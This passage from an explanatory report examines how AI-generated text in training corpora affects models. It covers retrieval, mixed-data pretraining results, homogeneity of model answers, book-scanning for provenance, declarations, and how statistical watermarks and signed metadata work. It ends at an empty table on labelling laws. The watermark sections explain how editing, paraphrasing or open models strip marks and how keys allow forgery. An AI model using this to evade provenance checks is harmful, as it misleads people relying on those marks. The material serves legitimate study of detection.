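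*Temperature, Not Knowledge* shows that a model can train on its own output with little loss of general knowledge, but not that rare facts survive or that a new model could learn them from the generated text alone.

### Whether retrieval makes up for the loss

Many AI systems use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's prompt. Retrieval can supply a fact that was absent from the training corpus or that the model failed to learn, and it can lead the model to mention one it seldom produces. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that retrieval made the information in models' answers more varied, though the benefit differed between cultural contexts and the answers were still less varied than web search results. This suggests that retrieval helps, but more varied answers can still get rare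 facts wrong.

A model also has to use what it retrieves. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open models failed to identify about 60 percent of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patient's relevant symptoms. Training on generated text may make this worse. In one of the medical loops, He and colleagues gave models a patient's diagnoses and medications and asked for discharge instructions. After four generations, the instructions included 69 percent fewer of the medications. Those models had trained only on generated text, so a model trained mostly on human text would probably do much better.

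Retrieval also depends on someone having written the document. Le models a population in which people can either research a fact themselves, which takes effort, or ask a language model, which takes none. If a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of research subtracts 0.3, people who do their own research gain 0.7. As long as the model's answers are worth more than 0.7, more people ask it, fewer write down new facts, and later models become less accurate. The process stops when the model is right 70 percent of the time, which leaves people no better off than without it. If research is harder for some people than for others, those who find it hardest still benefit.

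The outcome improves if people can check answers easily. When the effort of a check is set at 0.05 and people look up the truth themselves after finding a mistake, the average gain rises to 0.93, and what they write is correct. Retrieval could make checks this easy by linking each answer to its source. Le has tested this only in calculations and simulations, which assume that people do check and that the source is right.

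## Pretraining on mixed data, and what released models show

Most of the loop experiments fine-tuned small models on a few thousand texts, whereas developers pretrain large models on corpora that are only partly generated. Two kinds of evidence are closer to this practice. Researchers have varied the amount and kind of generated text in single pretraining runs and found that a moderate amount of the right kind helps. Released models have also become far more capable while generated text spread, though they often give similar answers. Very little of this evidence concerns unlabelled text.

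### Rephrased web pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters each, on up to 200 billion tokens. The ordinary text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced three kinds of synthetic text: crawled pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, crawled pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on subjects taken from the crawl. A rewritten page keeps the content of the original, whereas the facts in a textbook chapter come mainly from the model that wrote it.

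They then measured each model's average loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text:

| Synthetic share of the training text | Rephrased pages, compared with web text alone | Textbook chapters, compared with web text alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | No better | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds | Better | Worse |
| One third | Better | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

When one third of the training data was rephrased text and the training budget was large, a model reached a given loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Larger models benefited less, and a high share of synthetic text hurt them more.

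A finer search for the best share used about 400 of the models. The best share of rephrased text was around 30 percent, a rough figure because the search tested 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5 percent for small models and budgets, and rose with scale.

*Strong Model Collapse* had predicted that any constant share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Kang and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve to the loss of models trained on D tokens:

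L(D) = B / D^β + E

Here B and β describe how fast the loss falls, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. In a version of the formula that also includes model size, nearly every mixture with synthetic text had a lower E than web text alone, the opposite of the prediction.

But E is a long extrapolation. The researchers checked the data curve by using runs of up to 100 billion tokens to predict losses at 200 billion. The predictions were off by only 0.41 percent, but this check covered a single doubling of the data, while E is an estimate for infinite data and infinitely large models. The theorem also assumes that the human training data follows the same rule as the test data. Raw web pages differ from Wikipedia articles and books, so training on web text leaves an error of its own, which rephrasing may have reduced. The result is therefore good evidence that the theorem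 does not carry over to rephrased web text, but weak evidence against the theorem in the case it describes.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about rare words. The synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the crawl did, and models had high losses on tokens that were common in the test collections but rare in their training text, such as the Danish word "hvor". The mixtures still had a lower average loss, so the average did not reveal these high losses.

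### What to rewrite, and with which model

Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders of Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens themselves to find out which choices matter when a developer makes synthetic text.

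In most of their runs, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original web text. Both halves came from pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had rated highly for educational value. The score is an average over 12 benchmarks. Web text alone scored 11.82 if it came from those same pages and 13.77 if it came from DCLM, the best of the ordinary web corpora they tried. The table shows the results for four formats:

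| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures did better than DCLM. A plain Wikipedia-style rewrite scored only 13.14, so the format mattered more than the cleaner prose. Part of the gain probably arose because the tests also consist of questions. Text rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading test by 18.72 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Adding web text recovered much of that loss. Niklaus and colleagues connect the weaker results without web text to model collapse, but they trained only one generation of models, so the loss reflects what rewritten pages leave out rather than damage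 that builds up over generations.

The choice of test probably also explains a disagreement about the best share of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores when 60 to 80 percent of the text was synthetic, twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Loss on human writing measures how well a model predicts what people write, so it should favor a corpus with more human writing. Benchmarks measure how often a model answers correctly, and a corpus full of questions with answers trains it to do that.

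Both teams found that a bigger generator does not necessarily make better training text. In the main runs of Niklaus and colleagues, text from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 15.31, compared with 14.76 for text from the 27-billion-parameter version. Kang and colleagues saw an improvement between Llama 3 generators of 3 and 8 billion parameters but none between 8 and 70 billion. A likely reason is that the source page supplies the content, so the generator only has to reorganize it. If so, generated web pages will not necessarily become better training data just because newer models write them.

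Variety in the generated text did seem to matter. When asked for math problems, Qwen3-1.7B followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2-1.7B finished only 68 percent of its problems. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, averaging 16.55 across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen's text. Of 10,000 texts from Qwen, 7,619 began with "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues call this "template collapse" and attribute the gap to it. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, so repetition may be only part of the explanation. Across generators, rigid formatting had a fairly weak correlation with performance (−0.29).

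Rephrasing could even help with rare facts. FinePhrase, the 486-billion-token dataset that the team released, contains web pages rewritten in the four formats. If a fact appears on three pages and the generator keeps it in half of the 12 rewrites, a later model gets six new wordings of the fact in addition to the original three. But a small generator may drop or garble details it has never seen before, and neither study tested rare facts.

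### Why unlabelled text may do less good

A page generated from a one-line prompt resembles Kang and colleagues' textbook chapters more than their rephrased pages. Its facts come from the model that generated it, so it adds few new ones to later training data. The poor results for textbook chapters therefore suggest that unlabelled generated text could do harm at shares of the training data where rephrased text helps. The comparison is imperfect because the chapters also differ from the rephrased pages in style and subject.

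Developers who generate synthetic data deliberately also know which model wrote it, so Niklaus and colleagues could count the repeated openings in Qwen's output and switch to SmolLM2. A developer who crawls the web cannot change the model that wrote a page, and may not notice a pattern repeated across a million sites.

The third advantage of deliberate synthetic data is selection. In these experiments, the useful selection happened mostly before any text was generated. Kang and colleagues filtered the output only lightly, and SmolLM2 gave the best results despite its unfinished math problems. But both teams chose how much synthetic text to include and what to mix it with, and the choice of what to mix it with made a large difference. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote low-quality pages as tutorials, the score was 12.99 with high-quality web text in the other half and 9.63 with low-quality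 web text. When synthetic text is unlabelled, the developer does not know its share of the data and so cannot keep it near 30 percent.

The contrast is only partial, because many people publish text that a model wrote from their own notes, which is much the same as rephrasing a human source. Nobody has measured how many generated pages were made this way.

### Training on one crawl at a time

The nearest thing to a test of unlabelled web text is *FineWeb*, a 2024 paper from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *FineWeb* trained two models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, for a total of 192 models. Each had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens from a single crawl, after basic filtering and deduplication. Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the last few crawls were among the better ones.

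The researchers wondered whether generated text explained this. They had no detector they trusted, so they counted expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these expressions stayed about level until the early 2023 crawl and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that generated text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but that this might not hold for much longer training runs.

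The test was very unlikely to detect a subtle harm. At the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated, about 7 percent of pages in early 2024 contained generated text, less than a third of the current share. Hugging Face also compared whole crawls, which differ in many other ways. Its researchers looked for changes in the most common sites and for leaked test questions, but found no conclusive explanation for why quality varies between crawls. Generated text might have lowered the scores of the newest crawls while something else raised them by more.

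No one seems to have repeated this study since, although later crawls contain far more generated text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) replaced the list of expressions with Desklib's detector and averaged its scores by year for FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. The scores were flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. Both corpora had already been filtered, so a growing amount of generated text evidently gets through the filters. The average scores do not measure what share of the text is generated, and the increase alone is not evidence of any effect on a model.

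*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering web text matters less as developers use more computing power for training. This finding isn't relevant to generated text, because the web pages in the experiment date from before 2023 and so probably contain little of it.

In principle, researchers could test the effect of generated text directly. They could sort the pages of one recent crawl with a detector, then build corpora of equal size with the same mix of subjects, page lengths and sites but different shares of generated text. They could then train a model on each corpus and test it on both rare and common facts. Detector errors would reduce the difference between the corpora but not eliminate it.

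No published run seems to have done this with unlabelled books either, though the material exists. If the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected average 80,000 words, they contain roughly 1.5 billion tokens, more than the smallest of Kang and colleagues' training runs. Chakrabarty's team has already scored every novel for AI text, so comparing models trained on the different groups would need little further preparation, apart from permission to use the books.

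### What rising capabilities rule out

Since nobody has run this experiment on a large scale, people often point to released models instead. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists benchmark scores from 2018 to 2026. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023 and its o1 model scored 91.8 percent in December 2024, with 40 percent fewer wrong answers. After that, MMLU had little room left to show progress, and for newer models the list gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Capabilities have continued to rise sharply through 2026.

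These gains rule out the most pessimistic forecast, that the generated text already online would make each new model worse than the last. Developers have more than made up for any harm that text has done.

These scores do not rule out a smaller harm from generated text. Suppose that better methods alone would have reduced wrong answers on MMLU from 13.6 to 7.2 percent, but generated text added one percentage point back. The new model would still have scored 91.8 percent, and nobody could have told from that score alone that it would otherwise have been 92.8. Detecting the difference would require a comparison with a second model, trained in the same way on cleaner text.

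The theory that predicts harm from generated text also predicts that the harm would be hard to see so far. Only about 6 percent of a corpus drawn evenly from all the crawls since 2019 is generated text. In the linear regression from *Strong Model Collapse*, that share adds an error 0.36 percent as large as that of a model trained entirely on synthetic data. Sharply rising scores therefore don't refute the theory.

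The gains are also hard to attribute to any one cause. Developers may have filtered out much of the generated text, in which case the scores reflect good filtering and don't show that the text is harmless. Some of the improvement comes from synthetic data that was added deliberately, and some from later training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that runs. A model can improve greatly at such tasks without learning more about obscure bridges or rare diseases, or writing in a more varied way.

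### How alike released models are

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests. In their main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also used an encoder to compare the meanings of answers. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a single prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

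Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results with 15 newer models and with answers from 43 of the original ones. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5 percent of the new answers and 90.2 percent of the old ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the old answers, so they had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, such as pickpockets and glaciers, with no real second group.

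This corrects the description, but the models still look almost as uniform. Many of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several in one answer. When the researchers counted only answers that settled on one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a stronger objection to the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts, and those baseline answers typically had a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one question will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a river and a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of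 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Of all the original pairs, 61.2 percent exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling setting meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may be imitating its human sources. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service, but dropped the results because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

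Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of variety, from 13.8 to 44.8, and made the most common idea somewhat less common. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. In the terms used earlier for rare facts, the models had learned at least some of the unusual metaphors but seldom produced them. Later training will benefit little from this, because most people who publish a model's text will have used an ordinary prompt.

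### Facts that models mention

Variety of facts may be moving in the opposite direction. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways each and split the answers into 70 million separate claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is the share of claims in each group. A score of 1,000 means that the claims are as varied as 1,000 equally common ones. Variety rose between late 2022 and 2025 in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, though not in Qwen. The best system, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for claims from the top Google results.

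The scores mostly rose, whereas they should have fallen if generated text in training data were quickly narrowing what models say about well-known topics. But the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model could score higher by making more varied mistakes. Wright and colleagues also chose topics with a reasonably developed Wikipedia article, which excludes the obscure subjects where a loss would appear first. Within a model family, larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, even though they generally know more. The researchers suspect that larger models memorize more and so repeat the same claims.

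The web search is also not a purely human standard, because Wright and colleagues ran it in January 2026, when many pages already contained generated text. They recommend keeping such text out of the collections that models search, because it could eliminate the extra variety that retrieval provides.

For five of the eight countries examined in more detail, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language Wikipedia. This is probably partly because the questions were in English, but a reader who asks in English about Indonesian history, for example, may still get mainly what English speakers have written about it. A model could acquire this bias from human text alone.

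### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Similar answers from different models could come from generated text in their training data, but they would be likely even without it, because developers draw on the same crawls and Wikipedia. If two models were trained only on human writing, their data would still include the metaphor of time as a river from many of the same sources.

The later stages of training probably matter as well. After pretraining, developers train a model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings to make it helpful and safe. If raters prefer familiar answers, the model learns to give those more often. Wright and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Murthy, Ullman and Hu which reports that this kind of training reduces the variety of concepts a model expresses. Released chat models have all been trained this way, so tests of their answers measure the combined effect of this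 training and the pretraining corpus.

Models can also influence one another outside the open web. A developer may train a new model directly on another model's answers, which would make the two alike even if no generated page entered a crawl. A model can also shape a corpus without writing any of it, by helping to filter the text. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the quality filters for Llama 3's training data, and Hugging Face trained the filter for FineWeb-Edu on 450,000 ratings by Llama 3. Every model trained on FineWeb-Edu therefore learns from pages selected for their resemblance to those Llama 3 rated highly for educational quality, including pages written entirely by people.

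One model may pass a trait to another through text that looks unrelated to that trait. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data that had nothing to do with owls. A second model trained on this data came to prefer owls too, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same original model. It could therefore make successive versions of one company's model more alike, but it is a poor explanation for similar answers from models with different origins.

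Researchers could separate some of these causes by testing the same model before and after its later training. If its answers were already narrow after pretraining, the raters could not have caused that, though the shared human text still might have. Wright and colleagues tested only models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their scores cannot show at which stage the models gained or lost variety.

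## Establishing where a text came from

Many of these questions would be easier to answer if developers knew which texts in their corpora had human authors. Provenance is evidence of who or what produced a text, and when. It can be a date, a declaration by an author or publisher, or a mark that a program adds as it generates the text. An early date is the strongest evidence, because nobody could have used ChatGPT to write a book that was already on sale in 2021. Declarations and marks could cover newer text, but most generated text seems to have neither in a form that a corpus builder can read.

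### The trade in older print books

ISBNdb, a company that runs a large database of books, offered on its website to buy between 1,000 and a million printed books at a time for AI developers to scan. According to TechSpot, the company described print books from before language models as "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination", meaning generated text. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* reports that it also promised never to name its clients.

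404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* made the offer widely known in July 2026, and ISBNdb withdrew it nine days later. According to 404 Media, the company said publicly that it "has never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and that the page was "a test of market interest". The episode suggests that someone thought developers would pay for uncontaminated text, but it gives no indication that any developer did.

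Court records show that Anthropic bought books, but give other reasons for the purchases. According to the statement of facts by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons", wanted to avoid the laborious process of licensing and valued well-edited prose. The court does not mention generated text there. The scanned books also included Andrea Bartz's *The Spare Room*, a novel from 2023, so the company was not keeping to a 2022 cutoff.

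Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, quotes an internal document in which Anthropic's planners called its book-scanning project Project Panama and said its aim was to "destructively scan all the books in the world". The company spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year, often buying tens of thousands of books at once. Its suppliers included the used-book retailers Better World Books and World of Books. Anthropic told Sataua that it buys through regular commercial markets and that none of its programs acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

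Amazon buys books for scanning as well. A bookseller hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of about 1,000 books (Maiberg, 2026, *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). The shipment traveled from California through Wisconsin to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where employees said they did nothing but receive books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Amazon said only that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use".

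Employees there scan each book's ISBN barcode first, and FlowingData quotes a bookseller as saying that the very large orders never included rare books without ISBNs. Publishers adopted ISBNs around 1970, so a buyer working from a list of ISBNs misses most older books. The orders look more like an attempt to collect every book than a search for the cleanest ones.

Other booksellers only suspect that buyers want their books for AI training. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) reports that online orders at Half Moon Books in New York's Hudson Valley rose from about three a day to dozens, but the buyers are often unidentified. Avoiding generated text is a plausible reason to buy old books and would fit the Dutch request for titles from 2020 and 2021, but no developer appears to have given that reason.

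### What a cutoff costs

ISBNdb's guarantee holds in nearly every case. The few exceptions, such as *1 the Road*, a novel that a neural network wrote and a French publisher printed in 2018, are far too rare to matter in a corpus.

A cutoff date excludes a lot of human writing. By Reimers and Waldfogel's figures, a developer who refuses all Amazon ebooks from 2023 to 2025 excludes 2.65 million titles that contain AI text and 4.02 million that don't. The cutoff also removes books about later events, laws and medical treatments from the training data. Developers could limit this loss by applying the cutoff to most of a corpus and taking recent material from a few publishers they have checked.

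The stock of older text is also finite, though large. The volumes in Harvard's Institutional Books average about 246,000 tokens. If the 40 million volumes Google has scanned are equally long, they contain about 10 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in FineWeb. The amount of distinct text is lower, because libraries own many of the same books.

Destructive scanning reduces the number of paper copies. Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026) reports that sellers welcome the extra business but worry about irreplaceable books being cut up. Losing one copy of a recent textbook hardly matters, but when only a few copies of a book survive, losing one can also destroy evidence of provenance. If a company keeps the only scan private and throws away the paper, nobody else can check whether a later digital edition has the original wording.

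Legal access may change too. In the European Union, rights holders can opt out of data mining, which most lawyers now take to include AI training. Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) points out that books printed before the EU created this option in 2019 contain no opt-out notice. Publishers can declare an opt-out outside the book, but some have closed and some authors have died. If no one has opted out, whether a developer may scan a used copy depends on the directive's unclear phrase "lawfully accessible". Older books could therefore be easier to use than new ones, or courts could decide that a missing opt-out does not count as permission. In the United States, the distributor Ingram has warned publishers about bulk buying and offered them a way to opt out.

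### When the date belongs to something else

A correct date can still mislead, because the text may be older or newer than the dated edition or work. Suppose a publisher reissues a 1962 history of canals in 2025 with a new introduction and notes, which a model could have written. A developer who excludes recent books by edition date would lose the original history, which is entirely human-written. Using the date of first publication would keep the history but also let in the new material. Comparing the reissue with an older copy would separate the original text from the additions.

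A print-on-demand paperback listed as a 2019 title may contain text that its author revised with a model last year, because the printer makes each copy only when a customer orders it. The title's date is therefore good evidence of the text's age only if the copy itself is old.

A new translation puts old content into new wording. If a model translates a 1950s novel in 2025, the plot and characters are the novelist's, but the model generates every sentence. A later model can still learn from the translation what happens in the novel, but the text is not an example of human writing in the new language. A developer therefore needs the date of the translation and, if it is recent, some evidence of whether a person or a model produced it.

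Dates on web pages are the least reliable, since a site's owner can enter any date, or have a model rewrite an article from 2018 and keep the old one. The date on which a crawler saved the page is much harder to fake. If a passage is in a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021, it existed by then, and a developer who trains on that saved copy avoids any later rewriting. But a page that first appears in a 2024 snapshot may have been online for ten years before the crawler found it, so a rule based on crawl dates excludes some older human writing.

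### Library scans and corrected text

Libraries can offer old books and a record of how they were digitized. Harvard began scanning its collection with Google in 2006, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how 983,004 of those volumes became a dataset. About 60 percent of the whole collection dates from 1820 to 1920.

Almost a third of Harvard's collection has no usable date. Some entries have a letter in place of a digit, and for periodicals the date usually covers the publication's whole run. This is a minor problem for ruling out generated text, because Harvard released only volumes with no known copyright. US copyright typically lasts 95 years, so nearly all the undated volumes must be old as well. The lack of usable dates matters more to a developer who wants to know how current the content is. The Christian Science Monitor notes that the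 collection contains debunked medicine and colonial narratives.

An old book's wording can also change on its way into a corpus. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns page images into text and makes mistakes, especially with worn type or complicated layouts. A language model can correct many of them. In the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026), systems built on language models greatly improved badly garbled text without access to the page images, but their unnecessary edits could make fairly accurate text worse.

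*A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports a similar problem with using language models to correct scanned text. Despite careful prompts, the models invented errors that were not in the text and added their own comments. The study concludes that such correction "appears counterproductive" where scholars need a faithful copy.

The risk to a training corpus is greatest with rare words and spellings. A model correcting a scanned book may treat an obscure surname or an old spelling as a scanning error and replace it with a more likely word. The text has then been edited by AI, even though the title page correctly dates the book to 1890. This may become more common, since the Bodleian Library in Oxford is using AI to help transcribe rare texts. The library belongs to a group of research institutions that received $50 million from OpenAI in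 2025.

Harvard used its model more cautiously. A small classifier sorted each scanned line into a type, such as paragraph, heading or page number, and ordinary rules then rejoined hyphenated words and removed some of the page numbers and running heads. The classifier matched the reference labels, which another language model had supplied, only 71 percent of the time. But because it wrote no text, its errors could misplace lines but not add invented words. The processing removed just under 1 percent of the characters. Harvard also released the original OCR text, so anyone can check the changes or use the original instead. A developer who corrects scans with a language model could likewise keep and release the uncorrected text.

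### What authors and publishers declare

A recent publication date can't show that a person wrote a text, so a corpus builder might ask the people who published it. Since September 2023, Amazon has required anyone who uses its self-publishing service to tell the company if an AI tool created a book's text, images or translation, even if the author heavily edited the result. Authors do not have to disclose AI-assisted content, which Amazon defines as content they created themselves and then edited, refined or checked with an AI tool.

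Amazon requires authors to declare generated text but does not show the declarations to buyers. Developers who buy ebooks there therefore cannot use the declarations to identify generated text, and researchers cannot use them to measure how many authors comply. Amazon could use them to filter its own training data, but it has not said whether it does.

Even if every author followed Amazon's disclosure rule, the number of declared AI books would not match the researchers' counts. An author who writes a novel and has a model polish each chapter has nothing to declare under Amazon's definition, but a detector may flag much of the book. Amazon's distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted text is useful for training data, but it depends on authors judging their own work, and one who has traded paragraphs with a chatbot for six months may not know which category the book belongs in.

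Publishers send book data to shops and libraries in a standard format called ONIX, which has a code for naming an AI as a contributor, but they rarely have to use it. According to Hoopla, the industry does not require standard metadata for generated ebooks or audiobooks, so Hoopla, OverDrive and Amazon rely heavily on what publishers choose to report. Hoopla asks its suppliers to identify generated titles, and its blocking tools use those labels along with its own flags. If a distributor passed both on to corpus builders, they would need to know which were publishers' statements and which were the distributor's guesses.

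In January 2025 the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" certificate for its members' books. An author registers the title and signs an agreement that a person wrote the text, though small uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar are allowed. The Guild relies on the author's word, but it owns the mark and can act against people who misuse it. Because a dishonest author risks such action, a certificate is better evidence than no declaration. Very few books have one, and most human authors have never applied, so a missing certificate doesn't suggest that a book was generated.

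Voluntary disclosure appears to be rare, though the evidence is limited. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no disclosure of AI use in the 14,419 novels they studied, even those with a lot of AI text, and there was almost none in the newspaper audit. The result for novels doesn't measure compliance with Amazon's rule, because some of the novelists may have told Amazon privately.

People seem more willing to disclose when they have a legal reason to. The US Copyright Office asks applicants to exclude generated material from their claims if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and a false statement can put the registration at risk. That probably explains why the agency behind the synthetic-voice thrillers was so open about using AI in its copyright records. Those records are public, so a corpus builder could search them, but authors register only a small fraction of the books published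 on Amazon.

A declaration of AI use on a web page is easy to lose. Inquisitr's article about booksellers has a notice at the foot saying that its newsroom "produces stories with AI tools". The notice doesn't show whether a model wrote the article or only tidied it, and a program that extracts the page's main text may well discard the notice along with the menus.

Declarations are most useful when they say that a model wrote the book. An author gains little by claiming this falsely, so a developer can usually believe the statement and drop the text. A missing declaration is hardly evidence that a person wrote the book.

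### How a watermark works

A company that generates text can mark it without asking anyone to declare anything. A statistical watermark is a slight, secret bias in the choice of words. The best-documented one is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024 and uses in its Gemini chatbot. In simplified form, it chooses each token like this:

1. The program combines the four preceding tokens with a secret key to produce a number.
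2. That number gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The program draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities.
4. It keeps the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

The full system repeats this as a knockout tournament with many more candidates and a fresh set of scores in each round.

Suppose a model is completing the phrase "The ferry left the" and gives "harbor" a probability of 60 percent and "dock" 40 percent. If "dock" scores 1 and "harbor" scores 0, "dock" wins if either of the two candidates is "dock", which happens 64 percent of the time. If the scores are reversed, "dock" wins only if both candidates are "dock", which happens 16 percent of the time. If both words score 0 or both score 1, "dock" wins 40 percent of the time. These four cases are equally likely, so on average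 "dock" is chosen 40 percent of the time, the same as without the watermark. Unlike a low temperature, then, this watermark does not systematically favor common words over rare ones.

To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the score of every token and takes the average. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. With one round of the tournament, marked text averages

0.75 − 0.25 × Σ p²

where p is the model's probability for each possible token. In the ferry example this is 0.62. If the model is 99 percent sure of the next token, it is only 0.505, because both candidates are nearly always the same. Text in which the model had little choice, such as a quotation or a list of capital cities, therefore carries almost no mark.

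A weak bias is easier to detect in a longer text. Over N tokens, the average score of unmarked text varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. A developer who flags texts scoring more than three standard deviations above 0.5 will falsely flag about one unmarked text in 700. If every choice were like the one in the example, this test would catch about a quarter of marked texts with 100 tokens and 97 percent of those with 400. Real systems do better because the extra rounds add evidence.

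### What removes a watermark

Editing weakens the mark more than one might expect. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one word can spoil five scores. If someone replaces a share r of the tokens at random, the share of scores that survive is

(1 − r)^5

Replacing a tenth of the tokens leaves 59 percent of the scores intact, and replacing a fifth leaves 33 percent. In the example, detection of 400-token texts would fall from 97 percent to about 43 percent with a tenth of the tokens replaced, and to about 8 percent with a fifth replaced. A novel of 100,000 tokens would still be easy to detect with a fifth of its tokens replaced, because so many scores would remain intact. Watermarks should therefore work much better on books than on short texts such as product descriptions.

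A watermark does not survive a complete rewrite, such as a paraphrase or translation by another model, because hardly any run of five tokens stays the same. The new text carries a watermark only if the second model adds one. People who want their text to sound less like a chatbot may remove a watermark this way without knowing it exists.

Text from open models is a larger gap in watermark coverage. The watermark is added by the program that chooses the tokens, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave that step out. Researchers have tried to train the watermark's bias into the model itself, but further training can weaken or remove it.

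A corpus builder also needs a key or access to a testing service from each company that watermarks its text. Companies have reason to keep their keys secret, because anyone who knows a key can remove the mark or forge it on human writing. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a page was generated, but its absence proves very little. Suppose a third of generated pages come from a company that watermarks its text, and half of those keep a readable mark. A corpus builder with that company's key would detect only one in six of all generated pages.

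Watermarks can help trace what a model was trained on without anyone inspecting every page. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark. Under favorable conditions, they could detect this trace when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. If the method works at the scale of pretraining, someone with the watermark key could find out whether a released model had learned from a particular company's text, which would help explain why different models give similar answers.

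### Signed metadata

A publisher can attach a signed record to a file. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It adds a statement, such as which model generated the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed.

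A signature proves who made a statement about a text's origin, but not that the statement is true. A publisher could sign a statement that a generated novel was written by a person. Still, a signed statement from a known publishing house is better evidence than an anonymous label, because the publisher can't later deny having made it.

Ordinary text extraction destroys the signed record because the extractor copies the words out of the PDF or web page and leaves the metadata behind. Reattaching the record would not help, since its hash was computed from the original file and does not match the extracted text. Some developers of provenance tools hide the record in the text itself as invisible characters, but a program that removes unusual characters will delete those.

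A corpus builder can preserve this evidence by checking the signature before extracting the text and storing the result with it. Common Crawl makes this possible for web pages because it publishes them as its crawler received them, as well as in plain text. The signature cannot be checked from the plain text alone, or from a passage that someone copied from a signed document into a blog post.

### Labelling laws

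Governments have begun to require marks, but mostly with readers and viewers in mind, not corpus builders:

| Place | Applies from | Generated text covered? | Required mark |
|---|---|---|---|
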